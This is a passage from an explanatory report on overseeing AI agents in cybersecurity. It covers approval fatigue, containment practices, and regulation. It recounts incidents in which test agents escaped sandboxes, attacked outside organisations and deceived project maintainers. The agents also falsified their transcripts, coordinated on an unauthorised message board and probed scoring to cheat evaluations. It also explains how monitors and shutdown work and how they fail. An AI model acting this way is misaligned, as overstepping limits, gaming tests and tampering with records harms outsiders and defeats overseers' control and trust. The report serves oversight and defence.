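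Security analysts would probably do better than Yan's participants, who earned $10 for about eleven minutes' work and had nothing at stake. Those who decided every action spent about eight seconds on each. But more than a third of the actions participants saw were overreaching, and such actions are much rarer in real work, which makes them easier to miss. Nobody seems to have published a comparable error rate for analysts who approve agents' actions in a security operations centre. The 60% detection rate in the calculation above is close to that of Yan's most successful group, and the true rate for professionals could be quite different.

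There is more evidence about programmers, many of whom have stopped approving actions one by one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to the harm in 105. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Because all 290 reports involve harm, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

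One remedy is to show fewer prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that its coding agent shows 84% fewer prompts when it can act freely inside a sandbox. The same reduction would leave 320 of the 2,000 daily actions to review, which would take 2 hours 40 minutes. A security agent would probably gain less, since it can't lock a real account or isolate a real laptop from inside a sandbox.

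Experienced users may also be moving from approving individual actions to supervising the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. That could be a sensible use of attention if they interrupt at the right moments. The document also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

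Denying a request may not stop an agent either. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* worked with agents that look for another way to do the job after a refusal, so a reviewer may have to recognise the same bad idea several times. Still, human review sometimes works very well. In a recent incident, a software maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code, and the AI Security Institute credited human review with limiting the damage, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants.

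### The dispute over machine-speed defence

Human approval takes time, and NCSC has itself argued that defenders have less and less time to respond. In July 2026 it announced Cyber Shield, a planned national system in which "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against them. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports the agency's view that attackers with AI can already cut reconnaissance from weeks to minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that NCSC also expects fully autonomous attacks soon, from the first break-in to the last step. Cyber Shield's agents would work "without necessarily needing human intervention", according to Computer Weekly.

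The security company CrowdStrike reported that in 2025, criminals who got into a network took an average of 29 minutes to reach another machine or gain higher privileges. The fastest took 27 seconds, less time than an analyst would need for one 30-second review. An alert at the end of a 50-minute queue would be reviewed too late to stop even the average attacker. If a person must approve every defensive step, some attackers will therefore get further into the network while the request is waiting.

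The opposing view is that an agent's fast mistake can cause the same damage as an attack. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a fuller argument by Dave Chismon, NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. He argues that an attacker's agent can easily tell whether an exploit worked, and a failure usually does little harm to the attacker. A defender's agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded. It also has to act on live systems, where a bad patch could cut off staff who work remotely. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that organisations can't yet rely on agents for defence.

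NCSC, Chismon's employer, is also building Cyber Shield. The two positions are compatible if Cyber Shield is a research goal, and NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on the unsolved problem of making autonomous defence safe. But an organisation that read only the July announcement might reasonably think the agents were nearly ready.

In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues that fast attacks are not new and that stopping them doesn't require AI. In 2003, the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. The attack times CrowdStrike reports were also falling before generative AI became widely available. MalwareTech says the delay usually comes after the alert, when several departments discuss what to do. If containment takes 30 minutes, an average attacker can beat even an agent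 that sorts alerts in milliseconds.

Part of this case is out of date. MalwareTech cites a test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in three of ten attempts, and estimates the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success. GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded in all twelve of its attempts, the fastest for about $50. Neither model faced active defenders, so the tests don't show whether an attacker would outpace them. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a post from December 2026, extends the warning about AI progress to all organisations. The argument about slow containment holds up better, since it doesn't depend on how the attacker works.

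### Letting agents take reversible actions

The two sides disagree less about actions that are easy to undo. MalwareTech wants certain alerts to cut a machine off from the network and lock its user's credentials without waiting for anyone. Alerts for stolen passwords are a good example because ordinary work rarely triggers them. Most security products can already do this with a fixed rule. If the alert was false, an employee loses a few minutes, whereas "you can't un-ransom a network".

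Reversibility is not enough. NCSC's framework for judging automated defence also covers reach, impact, criticality and predictability. Reconnecting a pharmacy server may be as easy as reconnecting an office laptop, but patients could miss their medicine while the server is offline. Small actions can also add up. An attacker who learned what triggers the locks could set off false alarms until the agent had locked out half the staff. The hospital could guard against this by requiring the agent to ask for approval after, say, five locks in an hour.

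Waiting can be irreversible as well, since nobody can recall stolen records. The hospital should therefore compare the harm from a wrong action with the harm from a delay:

| Action | If the agent acts wrongly | If the agent waits | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | An employee loses some time | Ransomware may spread | Agent acts, analyst reviews afterwards |
| Delete firewall logs | Evidence may be lost for good | A disk fills up slowly | Person approves first |
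| Patch the remote-access system | Staff may lose their connection | The flaw stays open | Person approves, with a tested way to reverse it |
| Disconnect a ward server | Patients may come to harm | Patients may come to harm | Person decides, following a plan agreed with doctors |

Without such a plan, a tired analyst at three in the morning may choose no better than the agent. The hospital can also face this choice less often by separating ward equipment from the office network in advance, so that ransomware on a laptop has no direct route to the equipment.

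## Isolation, monitoring and shutdown

Keeping ward equipment on a separate network protects a hospital from both ransomware and its own AI agent. Even if an agent gets past refusals, permission checks and human approval, it can damage only the systems it can reach, and only until someone stops it.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had left test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. In October, three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA, responded with ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The agencies use "super intelligence" (SI) to mean what most people call AI.

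*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Unreleased models and models running with reduced safeguards are a particular concern. The practices may also apply to deployers, such as a hospital. The first seven of the ten practices cover preparation, detection, response and recovery, and the last three cover reporting.

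### Control incidents and near-misses

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only limits that the operator set to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

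The word "implicit" includes limits that nobody wrote down. One agent broke such a limit by deleting emails when the user had only asked which to delete. An event can also count without affecting anyone outside the organisation. The NSA (2026) announcement is slightly narrower, describing actions "with real-world impacts" that the user did not intend. A reader who relied on the announcement might overlook an agent that switched off its own logging and did nothing else.

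The missing firewall log shows how the definitions work:

| What the agent did | Classification |
|---|---|
| Deleted the log because a hidden instruction in an email said to | Not a control incident, since an attacker directed it |
| Deleted the log because a malicious insider asked | Not a control incident, for the same reason |
| Deleted the log while freeing disk space, against the hospital's policy | Control incident, if the loss is significant |
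| Tried to delete the log while freeing disk space, but lacked permission | Probably a near-miss |

The agencies exclude the first two cases because the agent was following directions from someone other than its operator. They also exclude cases where someone has deliberately backdoored the model, meaning trained it to misbehave in secret. Hijackings and control incidents need different responses. Investigators respond to a hijacking by looking for the attacker and closing the route. A control incident has no attacker, and other copies of the same model may do the same thing under similar conditions, so the operator may have to stop them all. Counting hijackings as control incidents would also make it harder to learn how often agents break limits on their own.

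The agencies also distinguish control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents. A control incident originates from an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, so one event can be both. The July 2026 attack, for example, was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI. A control incident may also involve no hacking, as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves physical equipment.

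Responders will often not know the cause when an alarm goes off. The hospital might need days to learn whether an email or a full disk caused the log to disappear. It should contain the agent before classifying the incident.

### Preparation: practices 1 and 2

Practice 1 covers technical controls, beginning with least privilege. Many test environments add a sandbox, often a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs on a real one. The agent can install programs, delete files or crash the virtual machine, and the operator can discard that machine afterwards. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which also makes it harder for one agent to leave something behind for the next.

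The hospital can let a testing agent attack a sandboxed copy of its network, but its defensive agent has to work on the real one. For agents that need a connection, the agencies recommend a strict network allowlist where possible, meaning a list of permitted destinations with all others blocked. The hospital might let its agent reach the log server, the account directory and the model provider. A blocklist would have to include every harmful destination, and nobody can identify them all in advance. The agencies also want all permitted traffic to pass through a monitored gateway.

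An allowlist extends trust to every destination on it. A service that several sandboxes share, or that has its own connection to the internet, is part of the boundary and needs as much protection as the sandbox. Someone also has to update the list as the work changes, so there will be pressure to make it too broad.

Agents also need to be separated from one another, and the agencies advise limiting communication between them to intended channels. For example, if one agent in a thousand would find a gap in the boundary, about two out of 2,000 isolated agents would get out. If those two could tell the others about the gap, all 2,000 might get out.

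The agencies also ask organisations to find and restrict the ways an agent could keep itself running or communicate unnoticed. They single out channels for copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and for running a model where nobody monitors it. Shutting down every machine in a test does not stop a copy running somewhere else.

Organisations should design all of these controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They therefore can't excuse a weak setting by arguing that an agent is unlikely to notice it, and a single barrier is hard to justify. Organisations should test their controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. The agencies add that AI systems should run these tests only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems, since an AI tester may also exceed its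 scope.

Practice 2 covers the human side of preparation, including criteria for how severe an incident is, drills, independent auditors, and a channel for outsiders to report that someone's agent is attacking them. The channel matters because an organisation that doesn't know its agents have escaped may first hear of it from a victim.

### Detection: practices 3 and 4

Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity. A live monitor with the power to block actions can stop an attack partway through, whereas a person who reads the log the next morning can only reconstruct what happened.

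Johnson reports that the agencies recommend using monitoring tools outside the agent's own systems and caution against relying only on AI to monitor AI. But Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

An organisation can divide monitoring between simple fixed alarms and an AI monitor. The alarms can cover events that should almost never happen, such as a new administrator account or a large transfer out of a test network. The AI monitor can review the agent's other activity and pass suspicious cases to a person. A second AI monitor adds less when it shares the first one's blind spots. Two monitors that each miss 20% of violations would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but 20% if they always missed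 the same ones.

Monitors depend on accurate records. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents involved in the Hugging Face attack and found that roughly 7% contained falsified entries. The falsifications METR noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out more extensive ones. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Their written reasoning suggests they were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than human investigators, but the effect on an investigation would be the same.

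A system outside the agent's reach should write the log. Keeping two records from different places, such as the harness's list of commands and the gateway's list of connections, also helps because a mismatch between them is a warning sign.

Some developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. METR found that the agents in the attack made no apparent effort to disguise this reasoning, even while working to falsify the record of their actions. The reasoning was therefore valuable evidence. Future models may reveal less in their reasoning, especially if training gives them an incentive to hide what they are doing.

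Practice 4 is to validate the monitors and secure them against interference. An operator can stage harmless violations and count how many a monitor catches, though real violations may be harder to recognise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitor better at detecting the behaviour involved in the attack. A monitor improved this way should do well against a repeat of the July attack but might do much worse against something new, so the staged violations need to include behaviour that the monitor's designers did not have in mind.

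### Response and recovery: practices 5 to 7

Practice 5, on collecting and analysing evidence, can conflict with practice 6, on shutting down unwanted activity. Deleting a virtual machine stops the agent and may destroy the best record of what it did. Waiting for a complete copy gives the agent more time. A responder can often avoid the choice by cutting the machine's network connection first, then pausing the machine and copying its contents. Single-use infrastructure makes the problem worse unless each machine sends its logs elsewhere as the agent works.

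Methods for isolating, monitoring and shutting down AI agents are still immature. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

Closing the program that runs an agent is not enough to shut it down. Like the agents Shapira and colleagues studied, the agent may hold credentials that still work or have started processes on other machines. A thorough shutdown cancels the credentials, cuts the connections, and stops other agents that might continue the work. None of these steps should require the agent's cooperation.

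The agencies want organisations to decide on responses in advance and automate them. Johnson calls the resulting rules "shut down policies". The hospital's policy could cut off any agent that contacts an unlisted destination, and stop every agent if two do so within an hour. An analyst woken at night would then not have to decide whether the alarm justifies interrupting expensive work.

Stopping a test wastes time and computing, but stopping the hospital's defensive agent during an attack could let the attacker spread. The hospital therefore needs a fallback, such as an analyst who can take over and fixed rules that isolate infected laptops. It should practise working this way before an attack.

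Practice 7 is to verify and strengthen containment before any agent resumes. Someone has to establish how the incident happened, test the repair, and look for accounts, files or messages that the agents left behind. Restarting a few agents first limits the damage if the repair doesn't work. According to Johnson, the agencies want executives to hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart. An executive may face more commercial pressure to restart than an engineer does, but can also order a costly delay that an engineer on call would hesitate to impose.

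### The AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated networks as tests of hacking ability. It ran seven models through a security challenge, for a total of 122 runs. The models ran in sandboxes separated from AISI's other systems but had access to the open internet so that they could download tools. AISI had turned off the developers' misuse classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

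In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. If it had worked, people who installed the software could have received the code too. The agent also tried to deceive the people responsible for the project, although nobody had told it to.

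A human maintainer refused the code. A member of the public, suspicious of it, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but admits that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Within about an hour of the alert, it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines, but by then the activity had been going on for up to three days. The team also disabled internal access to AISI's most capable models. The alert came from general security monitoring, which AISI had not designed to watch the evaluation or block actions as they happened.

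According to AISI, the agents behaved this way because they were trying to solve the challenge. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people or avoid deception, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed such instructions. The mistake in the prompt doesn't explain every case, since in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had the information it needed to solve the task as intended.

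AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions and cannot estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also uncertain when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world, and to what extent they thought the situation was a fictional exercise.

The numbers can't supply a general rate either. Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, but the models differed greatly:

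| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Dividing the 19 actions by the number of runs would be worse, because it would count each action as a separate incident when most came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Without that agent, some of the later runs might have gone differently. If the 43 runs of Mythos 5 had been independent, the estimated range for its rate on this task would be 11% to 35% using ordinary statistics. Because the runs influenced each other, the true uncertainty is larger. The estimate also applies only to this challenge, with the internet on and the classifiers off.

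AISI has since begun adding detailed network controls and live monitoring to its cyber tests. It will require a justification for internet access, check that tasks can be solved as intended, and audit past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

According to its technical report, OpenAI ran the evaluation in sandboxes meant to be separate from both its internal systems and the public internet. The agents were also meant to be isolated from each other. The misuse classifiers were off, as in AISI's test.

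Neither separation held. METR found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not authorised. The roughly 700 attackers came from this group. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some of it.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

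The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI gives more weight to their search for solutions online, though it also describes their interest in scoring. Many agents already had answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, but they kept going to satisfy a further check that OpenAI had never implemented.

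Communication between the agents seems to have made a large difference. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the others. The agents that found the board were often already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may not have caused all of them to attack. But they divided up the work and reached milestones that METR thinks a single agent would probably not have reached.

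OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent use a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents probing the internal network during an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert led to evidence that agents had taken over a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and cancelled credentials, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
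| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on internal systems | OpenAI began stopping runs and widened its investigation |

The restart on 7 July is the clearest argument for practice 7. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but the leaders of the response did not know how important the communication between agents was. The next day, agents had internet access and a new message board. Checking before the restart how the agents had cooperated, and whether they could do so again, might have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the missed warnings as the main finding of OpenAI's report, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

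Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. In this case, the victim's defences did more to end the attack than the operator's shutdown.

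OpenAI afterwards quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its frontier training runs. It is building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access, centralising its incident response and using much more computing power to monitor chains of thought. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes a full safety case, of the kind used for aircraft and nuclear plants, as an aspiration. This evidence is mostly OpenAI's own description of its plans, and it doesn't yet show how well the new controls work.

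METR's investigation was independent but limited. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which left out the May activity and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards and repairs worked. Three investigators spent six days on the premises and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They could not run the main model themselves. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. But it acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. The numbers of agents and messages are probably about right, since METR checked that its data contained the vast majority of the relevant activity, but its conclusions about motive depend more on interpretation.

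### An open setup and a closed one

Both organisations were testing hacking ability with the classifiers off, and in both cases agents acted against outsiders. However, containment failed in quite different ways.

| | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Permitted | Supposed to be blocked |
| Separation from internal systems | Held | Failed |
| Communication between agents | Messages left in public by one agent | About 1,200 agents on a shared board |
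| Time from first known activity to containment | Up to three days | About eight weeks from the first signs in late May, or 12 days from 8 July |
| Known harm outside | None found | Hugging Face's systems compromised |

AISI's sandbox boundary worked as designed. No agent tried to break out, because the internet was already available. A strict allowlist could have permitted the downloads the agents needed and blocked much of their other internet access. The incident therefore provides little evidence about how strong sandboxes are, and more about what some models will do when an opening exists.

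OpenAI's case is stronger evidence about containment because the agents got past an existing rule against internet access. A written allowlist would not have been enough. OpenAI needed barriers that did not all depend on the same services, and responders who would stop a run at the first sign of trouble.

In both cases the alert that finally led to containment came from ordinary security monitoring. Neither organisation had a live monitor that recognised the agents' behaviour and stopped it. Evaluators have reason to switch off a safeguard that blocks the ability they want to measure, but that reason applies much less to a monitor that would intervene only when an agent leaves the test.

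### Faulty tests or a wider risk

On one reading, these tests were badly designed. The organisations removed safeguards that the public versions have, then gave very persistent agents hard or impossible tasks. AISI allowed internet access and gave no explicit instruction against targeting real people. OpenAI left agents running after repeated warnings. The agents kept trying to pass a test, in ways the testers should have blocked, rather than pursuing some unrelated aim of their own. On this view, better tests and ordinary security would prevent most repeats.

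OpenAI's problems were concentrated in tasks that no model had solved, and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Fixing impossible tasks, closing network access and acting on alerts would all have helped.

The other reading is that the tests exposed a tendency that will cause trouble elsewhere. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) argue that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A member of the METR investigation, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic and for including almost none of the models' own reasoning in its technical report. OpenAI's accompanying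 post does quote some of that reasoning and also uses the phrase "warning shot", so the company's position is less complacent than this criticism suggests.

OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also stresses this finding. A better test environment can keep such a model off the internet, but it will still have learned to look for ways around the task. OpenAI describes this kind of cheating as common in current frontier models, which suggests the problem is not confined to one unreleased prototype.

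Similar incidents happened at several companies, so a single careless team is a poor explanation. Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of such escapes may have happened over the summer. Nobody has confirmed a number that high, but the range of guesses shows how little monitoring there was. That makes it less reassuring that nobody has seen this behaviour outside tests. An organisation that deploys agents may be watching them less closely than AISI was.

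The design faults explain why these particular attacks happened, but such faults are common, and an agent that reliably finds them turns an ordinary mistake into a security incident. Agents also get impossible tasks in ordinary deployments. The hospital might ask its agent to recover a log that no longer exists, and the agent would have access to the real network while it searched.

It is still unknown how often this would happen with a solvable task, explicit limits and normal safeguards. The oversteps that Zhang and colleagues measured are a poor guide, because most were far less serious than an attack on another company. AISI could learn more by repeating its challenge in a simulated internet, with corrected prompts, a clear ban on targeting outsiders, and no way for one run to influence another. If the behaviour almost disappeared, that would greatly strengthen the case that the test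 was to blame. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now arise earlier, while developers are still building a model. Safeguards that a company switches on only at release come too late to address those early risks.

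## Enforcement by regulators, courts, auditors and buyers

OpenAI chose its own corrective measures after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are voluntary, so no agency could order OpenAI to adopt them. The Five Eyes guidance for organisations that use agents is also voluntary. Nobody will fine an organisation for ignoring this advice, but it may later lose a contract, an insurance payout or a lawsuit because it did so.

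### How voluntary guidance gains force

The simplest way for a buyer to enforce guardrails is through a contract. A hospital can require the company that supplies its agent to follow the Five Eyes recommendations on separate identities and short-lived credentials. If the supplier agrees and then runs every agent from one shared account, the hospital can cancel the contract or sue. An insurer can apply similar pressure by asking about these controls before it sets a price.

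Courts can give guidance legal force even if the organisation never agreed to it. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable organisation would have, and so caused the harm. The law firm Polsinelli advises companies to treat such guidance as an industry standard that could establish duties of care (*U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI*, National Law Review, 2026). A judge need not accept it as one, but a claimant's lawyer could still ask the hospital's head of security why the hospital ignored advice from six national agencies, which would be hard to answer in front of a jury.

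In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care. A defendant should have taken a precaution if its burden (B) was less than the probability of harm without it (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose having someone review every request to delete logs costs the hospital $20,000 a year. If skipping the review creates a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million loss, the expected loss is $50,000 a year and the hospital should pay for the review. At a 0.2% chance, the expected loss is $10,000 a year and it need not.

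For agents, nobody knows the probability of harm (P) to within a factor of five. Guidance and published incidents matter in court partly because they make it harder for a defendant to argue that the risk seemed negligible.

Common industry practice is not a reliable defence either. In a 1932 case, Hand held a tug company liable for lacking working radios, which would have warned its crews of a storm, although most of the industry did without them. But following guidance can help a defendant. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence to some data-breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

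Overcautious guidance makes a poor legal standard. The May 2026 advice restricted agents to low-risk tasks, so a hospital whose agent isolated an infected server was arguably acting against it. But a hospital that kept its agent idle while ransomware spread might be accused of doing too little. The Australian and British agencies have since softened their advice, and a court would have to decide which version a reasonable hospital would have followed at the time.

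### Reporting after an incident

Hale lists the October practices on reporting as coordinating with affected parties (practice 8), notifying government (practice 9) and sharing information publicly (practice 10).

A victim needs technical details within hours, such as which credentials the agents used and which machines they reached. A government agency can compare reports from several companies and notice a pattern that no single company could see. Other developers need enough detail to avoid the same mistake. It usually makes sense to tell the victim first, since a public report might reveal a weakness the victim has not yet fixed.

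Practice 8 depends on the operator noticing the incident. OpenAI could not have warned Hugging Face about the attack before connecting it to its own agents, and it announced its role only on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

There is also no agreed threshold for reporting. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) says some practices may apply only above a certain severity, but leaves the scoring of severity to future work. OpenAI told California's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Without an agreed threshold, outsiders can't tell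 whether the other fifty or so were trivial.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The criticism seems fair in at least one respect, because a voluntary practice gives victims no right to see the operator's logs or receive compensation, and the operator decides how much to hand over.

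In the agencies' defence, they wrote mainly for organisations that train and test agents, and they do ask those organisations to open a channel for reports from victims. Victims can also use ordinary incident-response guidance, but it is written for attackers who hide, whereas the operator of an escaped agent may have a nearly complete record of the attack. A deadline for sharing that record would help victims a great deal, but only a binding rule could enforce it.

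### Laws for large developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act also has a chapter on such models.

| Law | Start date | Who it binds | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
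| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Registration, safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Annual audit by an independent third party |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Companies that supply such models in the EU | Risk assessment, adversarial testing, cybersecurity, reports of serious incidents |

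Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains New York's thresholds, which match California's. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which would take a machine doing a billion billion operations a second about three years. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In New York, every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must register and publish a safety framework. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in New York and California.

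Maximum penalties differ by jurisdiction. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The EU can fine the supplier of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

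A serious control incident may fall outside the American reporting duties. New York's definition of catastrophic risk requires a danger that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. New York also counts a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury as a critical safety incident. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and nothing published suggests damage near $1 billion.

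California's law has a further category for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records, but the category only covers deception that happens outside a test designed to provoke it and that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore contest several points.

European rules come closer to covering this kind of event. Companies that sign the AI Act's voluntary code of practice agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. But OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the attacking, and it could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model that was never on the European market.

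New York's incident reports are exempt from its public records law. Secrecy may make companies more candid and keep useful details from attackers, but it also prevents researchers from checking whether the state acts on what it learns. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests letting states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help other states without making the reports public.

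New York is still building its capacity to enforce the law. In September, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the new office that will receive the reports, and raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

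Requiring a kill switch would be a big change, because the state laws mostly let developers choose their own guardrails. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can penalise them for breaking it, which also gives them a reason to promise less in the framework.

Illinois tries to deal with the problem of verification by requiring an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices every year, according to Edinger (2026) in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, which was modelled on the other two states' laws, in July and blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass something similar.

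### Rules for organisations that use agents

A hospital that only buys and uses an agent has no duties under the rules for frontier models in California, New York or Illinois, regardless of its revenue, because it does not train such models.

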